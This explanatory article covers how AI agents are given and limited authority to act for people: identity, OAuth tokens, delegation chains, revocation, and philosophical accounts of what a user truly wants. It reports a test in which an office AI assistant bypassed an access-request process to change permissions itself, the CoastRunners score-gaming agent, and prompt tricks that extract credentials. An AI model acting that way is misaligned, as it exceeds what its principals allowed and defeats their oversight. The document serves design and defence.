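# How digital identities and AI agents can be made to act on a person's actual wishes

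## From a person to an agent that acts in the person's name

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, buying goods, booking travel or deleting files. The person it acts for is called the principal, or the user. The agent needs access to the user's accounts, and the shops, banks and airlines it deals with need a reason to treat its actions as the user's own. A valid login does not establish that the user wanted the result.

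Identity mapping links a person to an account, the account to an agent, the agent to its authority, and that authority to what the person wants. Any one of these links can fail while the other three hold.

### Accounts, logins and permissions

The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a digital identity as a set of attributes that "uniquely describes a subject within a given context". The definition comes from NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, whose fourth revision appeared in July 2025. In the context of a bookshop, an email address and a customer number can single out one customer even if the bookshop doesn't know who she is. One person can have several digital identities, as NIST notes, and the real person behind one of them may be unknown.

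Where the account holder's real identity matters, as at a bank, opening an account begins with identity proofing. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the applicant first submits evidence, such as a driving licence. The provider works out who the applicant is, checks that the evidence is genuine and the details are accurate, and then opens an account. It also registers one or more authenticators to the account, which are things the account holder possesses and controls, such as a password or a security key.

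Authentication happens at each later login. The person uses the authenticator, a verifier checks the output against the account, and the service opens a session. This proves only that whoever is logging in controls an authenticator that belongs to the account. Asking for a second factor makes theft harder, provided it is of a different kind from the first. A PIN on top of a password does not count, because both are things a person knows.

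Authorisation comes next. It is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes automatically from information about the account. A bank may let a customer with a valid login see her balance but refuse a transfer above her daily limit.

### How an agent comes to hold authority

The crudest way to let software act for a person is to give it the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The outside company that runs the software has to store the password. It gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time. To shut out one company, she has to change the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

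OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a short-lived credential with a scope (the actions and resources it covers) and an expiry time. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. When the printing service requests access, she logs in directly to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there, without giving the printing service her password. That server then issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to the photo site. The photo site checks the token and hands over the photos.

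Many AI agents get their authority in the same way. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) judged that the existing OAuth framework works well when the user is present and all the agent's tools are within one organisation or other zone of trust. The framework may be inadequate when an agent works across organisations or continues working hours after the user gave the instruction.

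An agent also often has a less clear record of what the user wants than ordinary software does. A click on a "print" button shows exactly what the user asked for. An agent may receive a spoken request and a scanned invoice, or a long email thread with one line on top, and South points out that it must work out from this material both the task and how much authority the user meant to give. Some agents use no tokens. They operate the browser as a person would, reading the screen and clicking, in a session the user has already opened.

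The NIST guidelines do not explicitly cover access on a person's behalf to application programming interfaces, the channels through which programs call on one another. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to handle delegation in "on behalf of" cases, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Their proposed project would start with agents inside companies and might cover the agents of private individuals in a later round. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, runs the project, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as collecting comments. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

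### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in January 2020, distinguishes impersonation from delegation by what the receiving party can see. When A impersonates B, A has B's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that A is acting as B's representative. A secretary impersonates her employer if she signs his name on a letter, but acts as his delegate if she signs her own name "for" him.

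Impersonation in this sense need not be fraud, since the user may have asked for it. Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation that is narrow in scope, brief or limited to a single use. But the other side can never tell the agent from the user. With delegation it usually can, because the token names both.

South wants delegation to replace impersonation, mainly for accountability. Services today often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them placed an order. In *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, a position paper for an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Saucier also argues that treating an agent as a logged-in user gives it too much access, because it gets the person's whole account, and prevents anyone from recognising the agent or holding it accountable as itself.

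Saucier also thinks "the user" is too imprecise a term for serious cases. His example is a purchasing agent that a company controls, that one department runs, and that may be working for another department or a client. A marketplace may need to know that this agent can ask for quotes, while the finance system requires separate authorisation before any payment. The record "the user authorized the app" leaves out who controls the agent, who runs it, whom it works for and what it is allowed to do. A private person buying something for herself fills most of these roles, so "the user" is precise enough for most of what follows.

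### Where the chain can break

The link from person to account can fail even when the login works as designed. Suppose a teenager knows the password to his father's shopping account and orders a games console with it. The login tested only for the password, which he had. NIST makes account holders responsible for keeping control of their authenticators, and a service that relies on a password alone has little other evidence of who is logging in. If the father has also connected an agent to the account, that agent will carry out the son's wishes in the father's name.

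In one US court case, a shop objected to an agent acting inside its customers' accounts without identifying itself. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser named Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon inside the user's own account. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that Perplexity chose not to send a short identifying text that would have shown Amazon that an agent was at work and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a federal judge granted a temporary ban in March 2026. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to the order quoted in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*.

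On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The user's browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only sent the assistant directions, so the court held, on the record before it, that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The court left its decision in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The ruling is limited because it interprets the word "access" in an anti-hacking law at a preliminary stage of the case, and the National Law Review stresses that it gives agents no broad immunity. It also gives the shop no means of seeing whether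 a person or a program chose the goods.

An agent's authority can be broader than the job the user gave it. Suppose a user wants an agent to find one hotel confirmation in her inbox. She connects it to her mail account, where the only permission on offer covers reading, sending and deleting. If the agent then deletes a folder of old messages, it has stayed within that permission, though she granted it only to have the confirmation found. The standard defence is least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access its task requires.

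That rule is hard to apply to an agent, because nobody knows in advance which steps the task will take. Booth and colleagues list this among their unsolved questions, and South says that setting a flexible agent's permissions beforehand conflicts with least privilege. Narrowing the permissions also has a drawback. South describes an agent that shifts an advertising budget towards the ads that draw the most clicks, which could mean hundreds of separate requests in a few seconds. A person who had to approve each request would soon approve them without reading them.

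The rest of the subject depends on the last link, between what the agent is authorized to do and what the person wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which only this link fails. A traveller tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

This case is hypothetical. To rule out other causes of the problem, suppose that the traveller logged in herself, the agent identified itself to the airline as her delegate, its token covered the purchase of one ticket on this route, and the price was within her limit. An auditor who checked the records would find every credential valid. The agent also did what she asked, since this was the cheapest flight. She had never mentioned layovers, perhaps because it did not occur to her that anyone would sell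 such a ticket. She did not want the ticket and cannot get her money back.

### An agent with no aims of its own

Economists have long studied delegation as the principal-agent problem. One person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has aims of his own and often knows things that she does not. A human travel agent on commission may steer a client towards the airline that pays him best, and the client cannot tell because she has not seen the other fares. Principals usually try to change the agent's motives by tying his pay to results, or to learn more about what he does by checking up on him.

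The agent in the Melbourne case need not have had a rival aim. Ellis and Huang argue that AI agents bring a new form of the problem, in which a mismatch can arise without the agent having any preferences of its own, because people cannot fully articulate theirs. The agent does not know that the traveller hates long layovers, and she has not seen the itinerary it is about to buy. A better commission would not help, because the agent has no rival aim for it to outweigh. To prevent the mismatch, either the agent has to learn that she hates long layovers or she has to learn about this one before the money is spent.

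Ellis and Huang regard unspoken preferences as the main source of error in their own setting, an experiment with choices between lotteries, which is much simpler than a travel site. They note that agents can also go wrong because their objectives differ from the user's, or through technical faults such as bad inference or invented facts. An agent whose supplier earned a commission on each booking would bring back the old problem of differing objectives, in addition to the problem of unspoken preferences.

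There are five main views on how to make an agent act on a person's wishes: the agent's authority must be provable, each of its actions must match a declared purpose, the agent should work out what the person wants, the person should decide at important moments, and agents need legal duties to the people they serve. Supporters of these views disagree on three questions of fact: whether people can tell an agent what they want, whether a model of a person can stand in for the person, and whether people notice when an agent departs from their wishes.

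## What can count as a user's true wish

The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington got what she asked for. Anyone who thinks the agent failed her must be judging what she wanted by something other than her words. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. The ticket matched her instructions, but not all of the other five.

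### Six readings of one request

If the wish is the instruction, the agent did nothing wrong. Gabriel objects to this view with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got what he asked for. He also describes an agent that researchers trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The score was a stand-in for racing well, much as a low price is a stand-in for a good ticket. Gabriel warns that even an almost correct stand-in can lead to disaster when a system pushes it to the extreme, and choosing the cheapest fare on a route pushes low price to its extreme.

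A human travel agent would probably have followed the intention behind the request and looked for the cheapest flight that a normal person would put up with. Gabriel thinks this is hard for an AI agent, because it may need a complete model of human language and of the customs that give words their implied meaning. Intentions also have gaps. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees intentions as parts of plans that people fill in as they go. The traveller intended to reach Washington cheaply, but she may not yet have decided whether she would pay 90 dollars more to save ten hours.

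The agent could look instead at what she has done before. Suppose she paid extra for a short layover on each of her last six trips. Her revealed preference is for short layovers, and the agent can learn this without asking. But many aims can explain the same behaviour, as Gabriel points out. Her employer may have paid for those trips, or she may have been travelling with a baby.

The difficulty shows up in the formula that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out as follows:

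$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected value of the result by her own standards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. If β and U both change sign, every probability stays the same. A traveller who hates layovers and chooses sensibly therefore makes the same bookings as one who loves layovers and consistently chooses against her own taste. The second explanation is implausible, but it fits the bookings equally well, so a system has to assume something about how people reason before it can learn what they want.

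Even when a system correctly infers a preference from behaviour, that preference may not deserve much weight. Gabriel notes that people choose things that harm them, through causes such as ignorance or addiction, and that people who have had little tend to lower their hopes to match. A traveller who could only ever afford the worst ticket will look indifferent to comfort in her booking history. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide, since a person may click on a link that neither benefits her nor reflects her values.

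Informed preference fits the flight case best. It is what the traveller would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them. She did not know about the layover, and would have turned the ticket down if she had. But nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so someone has to decide which facts matter and what good reasoning is, and then correct her actual choices to match. Gabriel, following David Hume, also argues that someone who knows everything and reasons perfectly about how to get what he wants can still want to hurt himself or others.

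The traveller's interests are what is good for her whether or not she wants it, such as health, security and relationships. Gabriel sees considerable merit in this standard, because people disagree less about the core of well-being than about which aims are rational. A very long layover deprives her of sleep, so her interests count against the ticket. They might also count against the whole trip if she is exhausted or in debt, but she did not ask the agent whether she should go.

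Gabriel uses "values" to mean moral beliefs. An agent that follows values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. He favours this approach because moral principles can combine a user's direction with limits on what she may direct. Moral beliefs give an agent little guidance on layovers, though they might count against flying at all if the traveller worries about the climate. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition as too vague to put into practice and defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". A designer can ask users about these criteria. If the traveller describes an earlier trip that she booked well, she may explain that she wanted to be awake for her sister's wedding. A low price would rarely count as a value in this sense, since people mostly want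 to save money for something else.

### A user who wants to shop less

The traveller wanted one thing, though it was hard to identify. Suppose instead that a woman sincerely tells her agent in January that she wants to shop less, and on a Friday night in March, just as sincerely, asks it to buy her a $300 coat.

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as buy a coat. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. When a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He thinks nobody is a person in the full sense without such volitions. He calls a creature that lacks them a wanton, because it follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one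 that is.

Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. The wanton addict may also want to abstain, but he sides with neither desire. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. All three take the drug. Three shoppers could differ in the same way and have identical purchase histories, so an agent that learned only from purchases would treat them alike. In Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain more truly his own by siding with it. If the woman is an unwilling shopper, an agent that buys the coat satisfies the desire she has sided against.

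An agent need not rank every remark about desires above every request for goods. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so as to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. Similarly, someone who says she wishes she enjoyed running has not asked for running shoes. Frankfurt also concedes that people can form second-order volitions on a whim and without serious thought.

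Second-order desires can conflict as well. The woman may want to be frugal and also want to be someone who enjoys nice clothes without guilt. Appealing to her third-order desires would only start a series with no obvious end. Frankfurt answers that a person ends the series by identifying so decisively with one desire that no further question arises for her. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles focus more on which of these higher-order elements a person identifies with wholeheartedly. An agent can't observe any of this directly and has only a message from January and another from March.

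### Whether the earlier self may bind the later one

The woman could try to settle the matter beforehand by telling the agent to refuse all her clothing orders until summer, even if she insists. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

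In his two lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling describes two ways to book a hotel room when you know you will want to watch the late film. Normally you make sure the room has a television. But if you now want to stop yourself from watching, you ask for a room without one, or might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The predicted desire is the same in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of the user's desires would not be enough for an agent to choose the right room.

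Schelling observes that bystanders usually side with the earlier self. Friends of a man who has asked them to take away his car keys if he gets drunk will have to answer to him the next day, when he is sober. Schelling also reports a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster. Typically one self plans ahead and restricts the other, which cares only about the present episode, and Elster takes the planner to be the authentic self.

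Schelling is less sure. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life, and Ahab begs them not to. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he began to wonder whether those thanks would prove anything. He also distrusted his own willingness to be burned, since nobody was about to burn him. He concluded that he could not weigh the pain against the life and was simply taking sides. He has a similar doubt about people who won't get up in the morning, because he writes about them only when he is awake, which leaves out the self that prefers bed.

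The same doubt applies to users who set spending limits for an agent, probably while they are calm. The self that wants to abstain is also not always the one to support. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia, whose self-control does not get the sympathy that self-control usually gets. An agent that held such a user to her earlier order to buy almost no food would reinforce her illness.

*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes a test: an earlier instruction has authority over a later one only if it better expresses the values the person still holds at the later time. If the woman made her rule to get out of debt and still wants to get out of debt in March, the rule binds the agent. But if someone has stolen her only winter coat, her new request may fit her values better. To apply this test, the agent would need to know why she made the rule.

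Psychiatry has a longer history with such contracts. Some patients with recurring illness agree in advance to be treated during a later episode, even if they refuse at the time. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) argues that the patient's authenticity is at stake, not her power to govern herself. A dissertation, *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), defends the practice and discusses the objection that enforcing the contracts is unjustifiably paternalistic.

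American law does little to help people bind themselves. Schelling explains that a guest at a weight-loss camp cannot legally oblige the managers to keep him there once he asks to leave. The main legal protection against impulse is delay, such as a waiting period between announcing a decision and carrying it out. An agent could do the same by holding every clothing order for a day and then asking the woman again. She would still make the final choice, and nobody would have to decide which of her selves was the real one. However, a one-day delay would not help with a craving that lasts a week.

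### Preferences that form during the choice

A person may also have no wish before being asked about it. Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, reviews two decades of research on decisions and concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them. The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which a person chooses A over B but puts a higher price on B. Theories of rational choice require equivalent ways of asking, such as choosing between two options and pricing each, to produce the same ranking. But Lichtenstein and Slovic report, in a later collection of research also titled *The Construction of Preference*, that choosing and pricing lead to systematically different answers.

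A traveller may never have considered how much she would pay to spend less time in an airport. Suppose one agent shows her two itineraries and she picks the shorter one, which costs 250 dollars more. Another agent asks what the time saved is worth to her, and she answers 150 dollars. Neither agent has clearly found out what she wanted, because she may have had no exact figure before she was asked. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, concludes that the way of asking matters. Whoever designs an agent's questions has some influence over the wishes users express, which is worrying if the designer also sells tickets.

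The research is consistent with some wishes existing before anyone asks about them. The traveller already wanted to land in Washington and not in Seattle, and she would probably have rejected an extremely long layover however the agent had put it to her. The question is likely to shape a person's wishes most on fine trade-offs, such as how much money an hour is worth.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct preferences, and argue that they do so from values and reasons. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The traveller first evaluates each flight separately on price, on comfort and on whether she would arrive at the wedding awake. She then weighs these considerations against one another according to the occasion, and finally decides. When the occasion changes, an agent could work out her new preference from what she cares about, much as she would, but her past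 decisions alone would give it little guidance.

People sometimes can't weigh their options against each other, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system should allow for that. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good, so there is no ranking for an agent to discover. By contrast, they list travel planning among the matters where people can often say how they would trade comfort against time.

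This reply holds only if values are steadier than the preferences people build from them. If asking people about prices can shape their answers, asking about values might too, and only experiments can show how much.

### Obedience, paternalism and harm to others

Suppose the agent shows the traveller the itinerary and she tells it to buy the ticket anyway, without mentioning that an old friend lives in the city where she will be stuck. If the agent buys a quicker flight because it judges that a well-informed traveller would prefer it, or that she needs her sleep, it acts paternalistically by replacing her decision with another judgement of what is good for her. The judgement is also wrong here, because the agent doesn't know about the friend. Even if the agent were right about the sleep, the time and money are hers, and Gabriel counts autonomy among the goods that make up a person's well-being.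 There is also a commercial risk, because a company allowed to sell people what they would want if they were better informed can describe almost any more expensive ticket that way.

People sometimes accept paternalism in ordinary life. As Schelling notes, they expect a friend to stop a drunk man from giving away all his money. But the traveller, unlike the drunk man, has unimpaired judgement.

The opposite objection applies to literal obedience, which leaves the user to bear the consequences of everything she failed to foresee. To be safe, the traveller would have to list every kind of bad ticket in advance, and if she could do that, she would have little need for an agent.

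An agent can meet both objections much of the time, because filling in what a user left out is different from overruling what she said. The traveller didn't mention layovers, so the agent may guess what she would want. Once she has seen the layover and said yes, that guess no longer matters. The choice is harder when a quicker flight costs 40 dollars more. The agent would break her instruction by buying it, but would probably disappoint her by buying the cheapest one. If the agent tells her about the layover and asks, she can state her informed preference and it doesn't have to guess. It cannot ask about everything, because people who get too many requests stop reading them, as South warned.

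Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose agent follow the standards of a good assistant, which include learning the user's preferences. Such an assistant does not assume it knows for certain what she wants. It gives her better information for hard choices and leaves the decision to her. It can also let her values take priority over an immediate request, which leaves some room for the January message about shopping less. Some developers have written their own rules for interpreting a user's wishes.

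A wish can be informed, stable and wholehearted and still be a wish to hurt someone. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people should be free to act as they wish unless this would harm another person. The traveller may therefore choose a miserable journey for herself, but she may not have the agent cancel a colleague's booking to free a seat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might try to dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse a request to harm others directly. The limit is not sharp, because buying the last cheap seat leaves some other traveller worse off, yet nobody would want the agent to refuse. Gabriel holds that such conflicts call for principles about the claims of different people, and knowledge of one user's wishes cannot supply those.

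### What a system would have to record, infer or ask

For the flight, the six standards would require the following.

| The wish is her | The system records | It infers | It asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Her exact words | Only what the words mean | What an unclear word means |
| Intention | Her words and the occasion for the trip | What a sensible listener would take for granted | Which of two readings she meant |
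| Revealed preference | Her past bookings and the flights she passed over | How she weighs price against time | Nothing, since it relies on her behaviour |
| Informed preference | What she knew when she gave the instruction | What she would choose if she knew the rest | Whether she still wants the ticket, given the layover |
| Interest | Her health, finances and obligations | What would be good for her | Facts about her life |
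| Values | Choices she stands by, with her reasons, and any moral limits | Which of her values bear on this trip | What mattered to her in an earlier choice |

An agent can follow a user's instructions without any history of her, but to serve her interests it would need to know private details such as what she owes and how she sleeps.

If a user commits to a rule in advance, the system would also have to record its date, the reason for it and the conditions under which the user may lift it. When a later request conflicts with the rule, the system would have to check with the user whether the reason still holds, and the user would be answering while wanting something the rule forbids.

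## The view that authority must be provable

An airline can't act on the traveller's wishes if it doesn't know that the program on its website works for her. Some engineers therefore think that someone must be able to prove who the user was, which agent acted and what the user had allowed it to do before anyone can ask whether the agent did what she wanted. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want any outside party to be able to check that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation takes the same position. The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues starts from the same needs but leaves the method open.

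### The case for proof

The best argument for this view is that something other than the agent should enforce the agent's limits. Suppose the traveller types her card number into a chat with her agent and tells it to spend no more than $900. South and colleagues reject this arrangement because it relies on the agent to behave predictably and to resist anyone who tries to mislead it. They would have her store the card with a booking service that enforces an explicit spending limit. The agent then can't spend $2,000, even if it misreads her instruction or is tricked by a web page.

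AI agents can overstep their authority even without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an AI office assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the person in charge of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had told it to. If a company lets such an agent use a shared administrator account, the change can go through, and the log will show only that account, not the employee who asked.

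Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, argue that an agent can never be the party responsible for the damage it does, since it may exist for only a few seconds and punishment means nothing to it. They compare it to a car that hits another at a traffic light, where the victim needs to know who was driving and has little use for the car's serial number. An agent's identifier may help a website block it, but a malicious person can start a new agent. Proof of authority therefore has to lead back to a person or a company, and the agent must not be able to lose or alter that proof.

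### One flight purchase, step by step

Most of the technical parts already exist, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine them. The paper is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards. Its authors work at companies such as OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business. For the flight, the process would work as follows.

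1. The agent sends the traveller's browser to the airline's login server. She logs in there, preferably with a passkey, a secret key on her own device that a fake website cannot trick her into revealing. The agent never sees it.
2. The server shows her which agent is asking and what it wants to do, and she approves.
3. The server passes a code to the agent through her browser. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, and to do so it must prove its own identity with its own credential.
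4. The agent presents the token to the airline's booking service, which checks it and sells the ticket.

The token is a short piece of signed data. A simplified, invented one for this purchase could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "airline-login-server",
  "sub": "traveller-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent-77" },
  "aud": "airline-booking-service",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_purchase",
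    "from": "Melbourne",
    "to": "Washington, D.C.",
    "tickets": 1,
    "max_price_usd": 900
  }],
  "iat": 1796083200,
  "exp": 1796083800
}
```

Each line is a "claim". The main `sub` claim, for subject, identifies the traveller, and the `act` claim, for actor, identifies the agent. The `act` claim comes from the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, and it makes this delegation rather than impersonation. Kasselman and colleagues also put the user in `sub` but record the agent in a `client_id` claim. The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, and the `aud` claim identifies the service that should accept it. The last two lines give the time the token was issued and the time it expires, ten minutes later, in seconds since the start of 1970.

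The booking service checks the signature, which would no longer match if anyone had changed the price limit. It also checks that the token is meant for this service and has not expired, and that the purchase is within the limits. Finally, it must confirm that the program presenting the token is the agent identified in the `act` claim. For example, the agent can sign each request with a secret key linked to its identity, so that a thief who copies the token without the key cannot use it.

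The language model inside the agent should not have that key. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any credentials and have the ordinary software around it handle them, because an attacker could use a prompt to make the model disclose them. Bucci and colleagues doubt that any model will ever be immune to a clever enough prompt.

### The three tokens of South and colleagues

The sample token contains only a name for the agent. South and colleagues want the airline to be able to learn more about it, and they want the user herself to sign the grant of authority. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets one service confirm to another who has logged in. The traveller logs in with an identity provider, registers her agent there, and then gives the agent its authority. The airline can check three tokens with that provider:

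- The user token carries information about the traveller. It is the same kind of token that websites already use for everyday logins.
- The agent token carries a unique identifier for the agent and can include its abilities and known limitations.
- The delegation token carries the traveller's permission. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for example through a hash, a short fingerprint computed from their contents. It also sets an expiry time or gives a place to check for revocation.

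Because of the fingerprints, the airline would notice if anyone attached the traveller's permission to a different agent. Her signature is also stronger evidence of her approval than the airline's own note. But in practice her software would produce the signature when she pressed a button, so it would prove that her device signed, not that she had read the terms.

South and colleagues give a medical example to show why the agent's limitations matter. A doctor's agent, which can read only text, logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard remark, which the doctor overlooks, that it did not use all the information. If the agent token had shown that the agent reads only text, the portal could have asked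 a human to review the video.

The delegation token is useful only if the permissions in it are right. South and colleagues distinguish between limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open, and limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". A computer can enforce a rule about a folder exactly, but defining which steps belong to drafting a report is much harder. They also consider plain-language rules too imprecise to enforce on their own, since people can disagree about which emails are "private". They propose letting the user write her limits in plain words, having a language model turn them into exact rules about resources, and asking her to correct and approve the result. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work, and an error there would produce a valid token with the wrong permissions.

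### When an agent hires another agent

The travel agent might pass parts of its job to other agents, such as comparing fares or looking up visa rules. The fare agent only needs to read prices, but if it receives a copy of the original token, it can also buy a ticket, and an attacker can trick it into doing so. The travel agent should therefore give the fare agent only the authority to read prices, and any agent the fare agent delegates to should get no more authority than that. Engineers call this attenuation.

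The standard by Jones and colleagues can record such a chain by nesting one `act` claim inside another. The outermost claim identifies the agent making the request, and the inner claims identify the agents before it. The inner claims are only a history, and the service must not use them to decide on access. Nesting therefore shows who passed authority to whom, but does not itself reduce that authority. South lists the lack of clear mechanisms for reducing scope along a chain as an unsolved problem.

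*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems researchers have built in which signed tokens prevent a later agent from widening the permissions it received. In some of these systems, though, a language model selects the permissions, so the tokens may enforce a bad choice. Smaller permissions can also add up to a large one. If the travel agent hires five agents and gives each a token for one ticket of up to $900, each token is within the traveller's limit, but together they allow five tickets. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that does so by tracking budgets and past actions, but its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

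Bucci and colleagues think the simpler rule of forbidding agents to pass on authority would make things worse. An agent that needs help could still share its secret key, which may give access to much more than the one permission, or relay the helper's requests as its own. Either way, the log would no longer show who did what. When agents delegate openly, each party can hold the next one responsible. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses the permission, Alice can go to Bob without knowing who Dave is, Bob can go to Carol, and Carol can go to Dave.

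A chain can also fail because of a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a trusted program that uses its own rights on something another party chose. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Alice is allowed to read a log file but not change it. She asks a service that runs with Bob's rights to process her file and write the output to the log. The service has permission to write to the log, so it does, destroying the billing records stored there. To avoid this, the permission that comes with a request should cover only the file or account the request concerns.

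Bucci and colleagues use the computer scientist Marc Stiegler's list of seven properties that sharing has in the physical world but online systems do not fully support.

| Property | What it requires | In the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Delegating causes no undue delay | The agent can get help with visas while a fare is still available |
| Attenuated | A person can pass on part of a permission | The fare agent may read prices but not buy |
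| Chained | A delegate can delegate further | The fare agent may hire one that knows Asian airlines |
| Composable | One request can use permissions from different sources | The traveller permits the booking and her employer permits the payment |
| Revocable | A person can withdraw what she delegated | She dismisses the visa agent and keeps the others |
| Accountable | Each delegator can assign a responsible party for each delegation | The travel agent's supplier answers for the agents it hired |
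| Cross-organisation | It works between parties that do not trust each other or share information | The airline and the visa service need no common login system |

The single token for the flight meets only some of these requirements. The airline's server issued it for the airline's own service, so it does little to show how the traveller could combine it with her employer's permission to pay.

### Withdrawing authority

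The traveller may change her mind after the agent has started. If the agent has its own token, she can revoke that token and still use her account. How soon the revocation takes effect depends on how the airline checks tokens.

The booking service can check the token with the login server at every request, so a revocation takes effect from the next request. It can instead check the token's signature itself, but then a revoked token looks valid until it expires. If the traveller revokes the sample token after one minute, the agent could still buy a ticket during the remaining nine minutes, which is a long time for software as fast as South's advertising agent.

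Kasselman and colleagues recommend two ways to shorten the delay. Services can subscribe to warnings about revoked sessions or stolen tokens, and when a warning arrives they must stop relying on earlier decisions to allow access. Credentials should also expire quickly, so that an agent has to keep renewing them and a server can refuse at each renewal. South points out that long tasks can last longer than their first token. An agent that watches fares overnight on ten-minute tokens would need dozens of renewals, most of them while the traveller is asleep.

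Revocation can also arrive late further along the chain. Zhou and Zhang mention sub-agents that keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, queued messages that go out after someone has withdrawn approval, and retries that repeat an action because no confirmation arrived. In the flight case, such a retry could buy a second ticket. Stopping every agent at once is not always right, because several people may share an agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes single links from the chain and lets a shared agent continue as long as someone else still authorises it.

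None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket at 10:04 and the traveller withdraws its authority at 10:05, she still owns the ticket.

### From the account to the person

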